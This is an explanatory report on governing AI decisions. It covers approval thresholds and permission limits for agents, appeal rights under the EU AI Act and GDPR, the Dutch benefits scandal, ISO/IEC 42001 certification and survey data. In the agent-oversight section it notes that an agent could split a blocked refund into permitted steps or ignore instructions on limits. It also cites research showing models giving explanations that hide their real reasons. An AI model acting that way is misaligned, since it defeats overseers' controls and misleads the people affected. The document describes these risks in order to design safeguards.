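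In MASAI, however, a human read every image. The public body in the table would leave 8,000 claims unread, with 100 errors among them. If the AI's risk ratings determine which claims staff read, its most confident mistakes will be among the unread ones. Checking a random sample of the unread claims would show roughly how many mistakes they contain. The body could also keep human review of every decision that would do the most damage if wrong, such as stopping someone's only income.

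### Overseeing AI agents

Having people approve each decision stops working when an AI agent takes more actions than they can read. Suppose a retailer's payment agent takes 5,000 actions a day, including looking up orders, writing to customers and issuing refunds. Reviewing one day's actions at a minute each would take 83 hours, or the work of 11 people. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), warns that excessive requests for intervention can also tire people and lead to rushed approvals.

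The retailer can instead require approval only for risky actions, such as refunds above $200, payments to a new account and irreversible actions. If these make up 2% of the total, a person would review 100 requests a day, which would take under two hours at a minute each. The retailer should define the categories carefully, because an agent could reach the same result through several permitted steps. Ten refunds of $200 to one customer cost as much as a single refund of $2,000, so the limit should also apply to the customer's total.

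Limits on permissions are a stronger protection because they don't depend on anybody's attention. If the payment system blocks any refund above $200 and allows no more than 300 refunds a day, the agent cannot pay out more than $60,000 in a day, whatever goes wrong inside the model. The limits must be in software the agent cannot change, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stay within them. The retailer could likewise let the agent read customer records but not delete them.

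A stop mechanism limits the damage once a person or an automatic alarm has noticed a fault. If the agent takes 5,000 actions spread over 24 hours, an hour's delay allows about 200 more. Stopping can also cause problems. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old order but not yet placed the replacement leaves the customer with neither. Article 14's phrase "safe state" covers this point. In practice, someone has to decide beforehand which tasks the agent should finish, which it should undo and who takes over the rest. The retailer should also withdraw the agent's passwords and access rights, since a stop button in the agent's own software may not work if that software has failed.

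Governments have begun to recommend this combination. PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies* describes a framework from Singapore that asks firms to limit agents' autonomy, define when a human must approve their actions and monitor them throughout their use. It also warns against trusting a system too much because it has worked well before. This is a particular danger with approvals, because a reviewer who has seen 500 sound requests gives the next one very little scrutiny.

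*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on OECD interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None said their organisation gave agents unrestricted autonomy. Many used checkpoints, where an agent works alone up to a set point and then waits for a person to review or approve its work. The organisations mostly deployed agents on structured tasks where someone could check the result and errors were limited or reversible.

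This restraint matters more than the checkpoints, since an organisation that chooses reversible tasks does not need its reviewers to catch every error. But "no unrestricted autonomy" is a very low bar, which even a payment agent with a $1 million limit would meet. The interviews also do not establish how often reviewers catch errors.

*Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) covers 31 organisations that reported to the OECD under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can use and the other systems it connects to. Some of the other 18 may do this without having reported it, but organisations that volunteer reports are probably more careful than most.

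One of the smallest firms in the OECD's group checks which connectors and other tools each AI tool can reach, and "what it could do without human action". This is a good way to find access that an assessment of the model alone would miss, such as the retailer's agent being able to reach the payroll system through a shared password.

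## Notice, explanation and appeal

When a reviewer misses an error, the person it harms may be the only one who can spot it. That person can do little without knowing that the organisation used an AI system, what counted against them and who could change the outcome. Organisations often group these three kinds of information under "transparency", although they can provide one without the others.

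### Four separate things

Notice tells people that an organisation uses AI. An explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision. A challenge lets the person dispute that decision, and redress remedies any resulting harm. Contestability requires both. The table shows how an employer with an applicant-ranking tool could stop after any of these four steps.

| | What the rejected applicant gets | What can still be missing |
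|---|---|---|
| Notice | The job advertisement mentions that software ranks applications | The employer gives no reasons for rejections |
| Explanation | A letter says that an 18-month career gap lowered the applicant's rank | Nobody will reconsider the application |
| Challenge | A manager rereads the application and agrees that the gap should not have counted | Someone else already has the job |
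| Redress | The applicant gets an interview | The same fault rejects the next applicant |

The four steps do not have to come in this order. An employer that finds a fault through monitoring can reopen old rejections before anyone complains. An employer can also publish an appeal form that nobody uses because applicants don't know they have anything to appeal.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre covers all four in its guidance, and warns that opaque AI may be unsuitable where the law requires reasons for a decision. The guidance is weaker on redress. Staff who review complaints should be able to start a redress process "where there is an obligation to do so", so an employer with no legal obligation could arguably hear every complaint without correcting anything and still be following the guidance.

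### What an appeal needs in order to work

Applicants have to learn of a decision before they can appeal it. Many employers never reply to unsuccessful applicants, who then cannot tell a rejection from a delay. Employers could solve this at almost no cost by sending a dated rejection that mentions the ranking tool and explains how to appeal.

The reasons also have to be specific enough to dispute. An applicant can't dispute "other candidates were a closer match", but if told "your 18-month career gap moved you from 85th to 640th", they can point out that the gap was parental leave or that the tool misread a date. The employer should measure the gap's effect by removing it and running the tool again. If the tool is a language model, asking it for its reasons is not enough. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that such models can give plausible explanations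 that leave out what swayed their answers.

An appeal has to reach someone who can change the result in time for it to matter. A helpdesk that can only repeat the employer's policy can't do this, and neither can a manager who takes six weeks to answer when the employer fills its jobs in three. Appeals are harder to handle in hiring than in benefits, because moving one applicant up the ranking moves another down. The simplest solution is to hear appeals before the interviews and add successful appellants to the interview list without removing anyone. If 60 of the 900 rejected applicants appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 20 hours in total. The reviewer should read the application before seeing its rank, because a wrong suggestion can strongly sway people.

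Finally, the applicant should not have to prove things that only the employer can know. The employer holds the other 999 applications, the scores and the tool's settings. It seems fair for the applicant to identify a wrong fact or an irrelevant factor, and for the employer then to show that the result would have been the same without it.

EU discrimination law already divides the burden in roughly this way. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. But in the 2012 Meister case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. A national court may treat the employer's silence as evidence of discrimination, but this helps only applicants who are prepared to sue.

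### The EU AI Act

Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III to tell people if a system makes or helps make decisions about them. It does not specify when deployers must do this or require them to give reasons.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only if the decision rests on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers private employers, unlike the rules on fundamental rights impact assessments, but not critical infrastructure or medical devices that are high-risk only under product law. A patient therefore could not use it to ask about an AI diagnosis from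 such a device.

Article 86 does not give anyone a right to a new decision. A person who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority considers compliance and does not retake the original decision, such as one on a job application. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues that explanations should therefore contain enough detail to reveal a breach, such as biased data or a lack of effective oversight. It also calls for deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse a request for an explanation.

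Applicants cannot yet use either right because the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), written while the delay was still a proposal, explained that Article 86 might formally apply in the meantime but would have no practical effect.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives stronger rights, but only against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It generally prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off each result.

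In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank a score for a woman whom the bank then refused a loan. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

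The effect on the job applicant depends on what the recruiter did. If nobody opened the bottom 900 applications, the ranking alone probably decided those cases, and the GDPR would apply even without SCHUFA. If the recruiter glanced at each one but nearly always followed the ranking, SCHUFA supports treating the ranking as the decision. It is less clear how far the ruling extends when the employer runs the tool itself.

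In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer can see.

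An employer in the EU therefore needs access to the reasons behind the tool's rankings, and should secure it in the supplier contract. BEUC thinks the ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both laws refer to "meaningful" information. That is plausible, though no court has settled it. The two rights would then complement each other, with the GDPR covering solely automated decisions and Article 86 covering many of those in which a person relied on the system's output.

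### Australia's rule from 10 December 2026

Australia's new privacy rule requires much less. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The program must use personal information, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from OAIC, the national privacy regulator, gives the example of a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The rule covers the spreadsheet if staff rely on the score to decide whom to call back first, but it doesn't cover a formula that only works out a caller's age.

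The organisation must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information such programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone and which kinds they help people make. The rule covers an employer that buys a tool to rank applicants, and HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that a manager's final approval does not automatically exempt the employer. OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) makes clear that the rule applies however long ago the employer installed the tool. In this respect it is stricter than the EU Act, under which old systems can escape the high-risk rules as long as their design stays much the same.

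A privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, so an applicant who reads one will not learn what happened to their own application. The OAIC says the rule does not entitle anyone to contest a decision or ask for details of it, and does not require organisations to tell the people concerned. The regulator hopes that people who learn about automated decisions will make better use of other rights, such as the right to make a discrimination complaint. Public bodies in Western Australia have had stricter duties since July 2026.

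| Rule | Notice | Explanation | Challenge | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | To the person affected | On request | Complaint to a regulator about a breach of the Act | No right to a new decision |
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | To the person affected | On request | Human intervention, in most permitted cases | Compensation if a breach caused damage |
| Australia's privacy rule | General statement in a privacy policy | None | None | None |
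| Western Australia's law | To the person affected | On request | Request for human intervention | Depends on the review |

Even general notice has been rare. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at the websites of 23 Australian government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed that they did so. Outside sources suggested that another two were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. The OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 were automating decisions, and neither could the people affected by their decisions.

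### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents accused of wrongly claiming childcare benefit could object to the tax authority, which paid the benefit, and then go to court, but these routes failed thousands of them for years.

Families came under suspicion in two main ways. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and that the officials received no information about why the model had picked a family. The authority also investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In one case in 2014, it cut off about 300 families. The model was therefore only part of the problem, and an unusually harsh rule caused much of the harm.

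Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit. For example, if care cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered €9,000 and a family could prove only €600 of its own €1,000, the family had to repay the full €9,000.

- Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family owed €9,000.
- Under a proportional rule, it had proved €9,600 of the €10,000 in costs, so it would keep 96% of the benefit, or €8,640, and owe €360.

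The appeals met only the most basic condition, that parents knew about the decision. They did not know that a model might have selected them. The authority often failed to say which document was missing, and some parents who later asked for their files received almost entirely blacked-out pages. Payments stopped before the investigation finished, and debts grew while many objections took far longer than the law allowed. Parents had to prove every payment, sometimes years afterwards. Judges had the power to help, but the highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Better notice of the algorithm would not have helped parents much while the courts upheld that rule.

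A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Nearly 70,000 applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, though many have waited years for a full settlement.

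The Council of State now allows proportional repayment, and a 2020 law lets officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Since December 2022 the government has had a public register of algorithms. Parents can learn from the register that a risk model exists, but not that it selected their family. The change to the repayment rule probably protects families more than the register does.

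### How often people appeal and win

Figures specifically for automated decisions are scarce. The closest large set comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. The insurers use software to varying degrees when deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, and the figures do not separate software decisions from staff decisions. The health research organisation KFF found that the plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in full or in part in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

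That comes to about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 successes, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten. The other 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. Most of these may have been correct, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends in a missing document. But if one in five was wrong, that would be about 565,000 errors, nearly twice the number of refusals that appeals changed.

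A high success rate on appeal can also mislead in the other direction. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that more than 90% of appeals succeed, that the tool is therefore wrong 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. By the families' figures, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, whose outcomes would be little evidence of whether the other 998 refusals were correct.

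US federal policy M-25-21 requires agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, though some agencies have yet to provide a way to appeal. Agencies with an appeal process could publish how many people received an adverse decision, how many appealed, how many won and how long the appeals took.

### Errors that individual appeals miss

Critics argue that individual appeals are the wrong remedy for a faulty system, because each appeal corrects one case and leaves the fault in place. People who appeal also tend to have the time, confidence or legal help to do so, and the people a system harms most may have none of these.

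Defenders reply that an organisation can look for patterns across appeals. Suppose that 15% of the 900 rejected applicants have career gaps. If they were as likely to appeal as everyone else, they would make up about nine of the 60 appellants, but the employer counts 24. People with gaps might be more willing to complain, but that would not easily explain why 18 of their 24 appeals succeeded, compared with three of the other 36. The employer has good reason to fix the tool and reread the applications of all 135 people with career gaps, including the 111 who never appealed.

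Appeals and complaints can expose a wider problem only if someone looks for a pattern in them and acts on it. In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many of her clients had the same problem, and the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of that group of families in 2017. The tax authority had received the same complaints, but most families waited years longer for help. An organisation can reduce the risk of such delays by sending appeal statistics to someone who did not choose the system, and by checking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

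Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used its rule-based MiDAS software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state sent many of the notices to old addresses or unused online accounts, so some people missed the 30-day limit for appeals and learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. After people sued, the state reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and found no fraud in 93% of them. The review included people who had never seen a notice and so could not have appealed in time.

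## What international standards add and what a certificate shows

Most of the practices described so far take place inside an organisation, where applicants, patients and customers cannot see them. A certificate from an outside auditor can give these people some assurance, but the main certificate for AI covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation can earn it without any outsider testing one of those systems.

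### How the standards divide the work

Four of the five main documents come from ISO, the international standards body, which publishes the AI ones jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The fifth comes from NIST.

| Document | What it provides | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | A method for managing any kind of risk | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on applying that method to AI | No |
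| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 72 outcomes to aim for | No |

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are normally the organisation's own. Suppose the employer's ranking tool rejects 20 qualified people with career gaps, but the employer still fills every post with good staff. Under this definition the risk looks small, because the employer's objectives have hardly suffered. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is much closer to how a rejected applicant would see it. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this difference by requiring organisations to assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society as well. ISO/IEC 42005 offers a method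 for that assessment.

The NIST framework sorts its outcomes into four functions. Under Govern, the employer sets policies and gives people authority over the ranking tool. Under Map, it works out what the tool is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests how often the tool overlooks qualified people, and under Manage it decides what to do about the results. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) pairs the Govern function with the ISO guidance on leadership, roles, resources and consultation, so the two overlap heavily.

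NIST is revising the framework, which dates from January 2023. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Some commercial blogs describe a version 2.0, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* offers only version 1.0, a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure. Two of the framework's current outcomes call for demographic diversity in the teams that work on AI risk, and these seem likely to be removed. Another calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias. This one matters more to applicants, but it is unclear whether the revision will affect it.

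### ISO/IEC 42001 in operation

The standard has seven clauses of requirements, numbered 4 to 10, and an annex of 38 controls. FSI Agent Governance Framework's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Crosswalk* describes the structure as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, which ISO's standards for quality and information security share. For the employer with the ranking tool, the cycle would go roughly like this:

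1. The employer sets the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that the management system covers. It might choose recruitment at head office.
2. Senior managers issue an AI policy, set objectives and give people roles and authority.
3. The employer assesses the risks and, separately, the tool's possible consequences for people. It has to take the second assessment into account in the first.
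4. It chooses controls and compares them with the 38 in Annex A. In a document called the statement of applicability, it gives its reasons for each control it includes or leaves out. An employer that buys its tool could reasonably leave out a control on preparing training data.
5. It puts the controls into effect and keeps records. For example, a recruiter logs each check of a low-ranked application with a career gap.
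6. An internal auditor, who must not audit their own work, checks whether all this is happening.
7. Senior managers review the audit results, and decide what to change.
8. When something has gone wrong, the employer corrects it, looks for the cause, finds out whether the same thing has happened elsewhere and later checks that the correction worked.

An employer that wants a certificate then hires a certifier, whose auditors read the employer's documents before visiting to see whether staff follow them. Flux Point Studios, a software supplier, says that the audit covers clauses 4 to 10 and whichever Annex A controls apply, and that the auditors return every year. A certificate normally lasts three years.

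ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what auditors of AI management systems must know about AI and how much time they need for an audit. It appeared in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so certifiers issued the earliest certificates under general rules for auditing management systems. A buyer shown an early certificate could ask whether the certifier has since met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006.

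### The six practices compared with the standards

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre says its guidance aligns with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and refers readers to a crosswalk, a table that matches one document to another. But the crosswalk in its appendix covers only Australia's 2024 standard. The table below therefore pairs each of the six practices with the closest NIST outcomes, and with the ISO clauses that a NIST-hosted crosswalk matches to those outcomes. Numbers that begin with A refer to controls in Annex A.

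| Practice | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Govern 2.1, 2.3 | 5.1, 5.3, 9.3, A.3.2 | Close match. The standard adds a formal management review, but asks for defined roles, not a named person for every system |
| 2. Understand impacts | Map 1.1, 3.2; Measure 3.3 | 6.1.4, 8.4, A.5.2 to A.5.5; for appeals, only A.8.2 to A.8.4 | The standard is more demanding on impact assessment. It has no requirement for appeals |
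| 3. Measure and manage risks | Govern 1.3, 1.5; Map 1.5; Manage 1.2, 1.3 | 6.1.1 to 6.1.3, 8.2, 8.3 | The standard is more demanding, because omitted controls need reasons. It does not list unacceptable uses |
| 4. Share essential information | Govern 1.6, 4.2; Map 2.2 | A.4.2 to A.4.6, A.8.2, A.8.5 | Partial match. The nearest equivalent to an AI register is a set of records about resources |
| 5. Test and monitor | Measure 2.3 to 2.6 | 9.1, A.6.2.4, A.6.2.6 | Close match. None of the three sets a pass mark |
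| 6. Maintain human control | Govern 3.2; Map 3.5; Manage 2.4 | A.6.1.3, A.8.2, A.9.3, A.9.4 | Partial match. The standard has no separate control for switching a system off |

Although the crosswalk appears on a government website, Microsoft supplied it, working from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* cautions that a listing implies neither endorsement nor full coverage. The crosswalk also contains errors, such as giving control B.3.2 two different titles. It is good enough to show which subjects overlap, but an organisation preparing for an audit needs the standard itself.

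In practice, the Australian guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 differ most in how they treat omissions. The Actuaries Institute's *Understanding Australia's AI6* tells members "don't do it just because it's on the list" if a point in the guidance does not suit their organisation. That is sensible advice about voluntary guidance, and an organisation does not have to tell anyone what it left out. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation cannot skip any of clauses 4 to 10, and an auditor reads its reasons for omitting a control.

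#### Appeals

Under the NIST framework, organisations should let affected people "report problems and appeal system outcomes". The crosswalk matches this provision to three ISO controls: information for users, communication of incidents, and external reporting. External reporting gives outsiders a way to report harm. An applicant could use it to tell the employer that the tool had misread parental leave as a career gap, and the employer could meet the control by acknowledging and logging the report while leaving the rejection in place. The Australian guidance goes further than the certifiable standard on this point because it calls for ways to challenge and appeal decisions.

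#### Unacceptable uses

None of the three documents names a use that an organisation must refuse. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should identify uses that pose an unacceptable risk, but they do so "in line with the organisation's risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001 likewise requires organisations to write their own criteria for distinguishing acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

By contrast, the EU AI Act bans some uses, including most AI that infers employees' emotions at work. The standard requires employers to identify their legal duties, so an employer in the EU would find that ban. In a country without such a law, an employer could write a policy for an emotion-reading tool, assess its impact, accept the risk and keep its certificate.

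### Whether "certified" means "safe"

A supplier might offer its certificate as evidence that a tool is safe for ranking applicants. That inference depends on four conditions, each of which can fail separately: the certificate covers this use, the organisation's limits are strict enough, the auditors looked at this system, and their audit shows how well it performs.

The organisation chooses the certificate's scope, so a bank could obtain one that covers its customer service chatbot but not its credit model. Even a broad scope may include uses with very different levels of risk. The Actuaries Institute describes a motor insurer's pricing model that might be low-risk when it produces indicative quotes and high-risk when it automatically declines applicants. One certificate could cover both uses. A supplier's certificate normally covers how the supplier develops and maintains its tool, not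 the settings its customers choose.

The organisation also chooses its own risk tolerance, which can produce perverse results. In a hypothetical example, two employers test their ranking tools the same way.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit it has set for wrongful rejections | 5 per 1,000 | 50 per 1,000 |
| Rate its own test finds | 6 per 1,000 | 40 per 1,000 |
| Response | Carries on without recording a decision | Records the result and approves the tool |
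| Likely audit finding | Breach of the standard | No breach |

Employer B's tool wrongly rejects nearly seven times as many people as Employer A's, but only Employer A has broken its own rules. An auditor could ask Employer B how it chose a limit of 50, and could object if the employer had ignored its own impact assessment. But the standard sets no maximum for the auditor to cite.

Auditors work from samples. Suppose an organisation has 60 AI systems, three of which have seriously deficient records, and the auditors pick six systems at random.

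- The chance that they miss all three is (54 ÷ 60) × (53 ÷ 59) × (52 ÷ 58), or about 72%.
- If they draw a fresh sample on each of three annual visits, the chance that they miss all three every time is 0.72³, or about 38%.

Good auditors would probably pick the ranking tool ahead of an assistant that books meeting rooms, so high-stakes uses are more likely to be examined than if auditors chose at random. But they can only do this if the organisation has listed the tool and described it honestly.

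The last premise is the weakest, because auditors do not test the product. They check that the organisation set acceptance criteria, ran tests and acted on the results. For example, a certifier could have confirmed that Epic defined a measure of accuracy for its first sepsis model, tested the model and got good results. The model still missed most sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

Workday announced in 2025, while defending itself in *Mobley v. Workday*, that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate does very little to settle the dispute, because an audit of Workday's management system would not normally measure whether its features rejected older applicants more often.

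An employer that receives a certificate from a supplier should therefore also ask for its scope, the statement of applicability, and test results on applicants like the employer's own, because the certificate alone gives some information about the supplier's paperwork but almost none about the tool.

### The defence of certification

Defenders of management systems can accept all of this, because they claim only that the system makes failures possible to find, not that it prevents them all. Suppose the recruiter who checks low-ranked applications with career gaps gets busy in March and stops. In most organisations, this failure would leave no record. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the log of checks would end in March, an internal auditor could see that, and the employer would then have to find out why the checks stopped and whether others had lapsed too.

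Some US hospitals could not say whether anyone had monitored their predictive models. ISO/IEC 42001 would help, because a hospital that followed it would have to decide what to monitor and keep the results. A certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, which gives senior managers a reason to deal with findings they could otherwise ignore.

No good study seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm, but older standards with a similar structure offer some evidence. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel compared US workplaces certified for occupational safety management with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces were safer to begin with, and their injury rates also fell after certification. This suggests that such systems can have practical benefits beyond documentation.

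The result may not fully apply to AI. A factory knows when a machine has injured a worker, so it can use what it learns from the failure to improve its management system. An employer rarely learns that it rejected a good applicant, so its records could be complete and still contain no errors of this kind. The defence is much stronger for systems whose mistakes are discovered, such as a payment agent that refunds the wrong customer.

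Certifiers also have a conflict of interest, because the organisations they audit choose and pay them. Accreditation, in which a national body checks the certifiers, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Commercial pressure can make audits more or less rigorous. *ISO 42001 vs NIST AI RMF vs GfAA*, from the Australian IT company Epic IT, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 to firms whose large corporate or government customers vet their suppliers. Those customers can insist on a serious audit, or they can accept any certificate that meets their formal requirements.

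There seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Even a reliable count would give little information about high-stakes uses, because one certificate may cover a single AI system or several hundred.

### Why the certificate does not satisfy the EU AI Act

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Under EU product law, regulators presume that a provider following one of these standards meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show otherwise. This presumption of conformity arises only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes.

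The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, so a certificate creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act. One good reason for this is that the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights whatever level of risk a company is willing to accept, whereas the ISO standard starts from the company's own risk criteria. Another is that the Act requires providers to have procedures for specific legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents to regulators, which an international standard does not cover in that form. A certified company will still have done much of the groundwork, because it has assigned roles, keeps records and runs internal audits.

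Europe now has its own standard, EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, describes it as the first standard to support the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission cited the standard in October 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October.

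The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EN 18286 mainly covers one of them, quality management. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were late.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, expects EN 18286 to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It may well do so, because a company following it has to turn the Act's legal requirements into procedures that someone can check. But EN 18286 is also a management standard, so it shares many of the limits of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A provider could follow it and still sell a tool that works badly for a particular employer's applicants.

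The employer gets no presumption of conformity from EN 18286 unless it has become a provider. If it only uses the ranking tool, it has to show another way that it meets its duties under Article 26. If its supplier follows the standard, the employer may benefit indirectly from clearer instructions and earlier warning of faults.

Much of what the Act means in practice will depend on the remaining standards, since the Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Private standards bodies write them in committees where many of the experts work for companies. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to the finished text is also a problem, because EN 18286 is sold as a PDF and a rejected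 applicant who wants to know what the supplier of the ranking tool promised to do may have to buy a copy.

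## How many organisations carry out the practices

Survey estimates of the share of organisations that govern their AI responsibly range from 6% to 98%, depending on the question. For example, the employer with the applicant-ranking tool has an AI policy once someone has written one, even if no recruiter reads it. If one of its managers tells a survey company that it tests its AI for bias, the manager may mean that someone once tested a different tool. Only test results that an outsider can check would show that the employer tests the ranking tool. Almost all the available figures count policies or managers' answers, and very few come from direct checks of what organisations do.

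### The Australian Responsible AI Index

The most detailed figures are in the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), an online survey by Fifth Quadrant, an Australian market research company. Its 418 respondents, surveyed in April and May 2025, all led or strongly influenced their organisation's AI strategy. Their organisations had at least 20 employees and were using AI or introducing it, so the Index leaves out the very small firms that make up most Australian businesses. The National AI Centre, which publishes the six practices, sponsored the survey. The survey came before those practices, so its questions follow the ten guardrails of 2024.

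Fifth Quadrant asked each organisation which of 45 specific practices it had carried out. On average, organisations had carried out about 14 of them (32%).

| Practice | Organisations that said they had done it |
|---|---|
| Documented how they develop AI | 49% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% |
| Made it possible for people to intervene in critical AI decisions | 37% |
| Set up a formal process for challenging AI decisions | 36% |
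| Tested models regularly and rigorously | 34% |
| Assessed the impacts of their AI | 30% |
| Gave people clearly designated responsibility for AI | 25% |
| Assessed a supplier's claims about performance | 21% |

The last figure is the most worrying for people affected by AI systems that organisations buy. More than two-thirds of the organisations used AI from outside suppliers. Fewer than a third of these buyers had assessed a supplier's claims, even if every organisation that did so was a buyer. The others risk using a system that performs worse than its supplier claims, as hospitals did when they trusted Epic's figures for its first sepsis model.

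By contrast, 94% of organisations said they had AI standards or guidelines of some kind in place, and 36% named the ISO standard for AI management systems, though they did not have to show a certificate. Only 25% of the same respondents had designated roles, so most of these organisations had guidelines but nobody clearly responsible for following them.

### How plans raise the score

The Index scores each organisation out of 100, and the average was 43. An organisation earns two points for each practice it has carried out, one for each it plans and none otherwise. Fifth Quadrant sorts the practices into five areas, including fairness and transparency, and rescales each area to a maximum of 20 points.

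An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had carried out none would therefore get half the points in every area, or 50 in total. That score would put it in the "implementing" group, ahead of the 65% of organisations that scored below 50.

| Group | Score | Share of organisations | Average score | Practices carried out, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | 16 | 4–5 of 45 |
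| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 37 | 11–12 |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | 57 | 18–19 |
| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | 81 | 32–33 |

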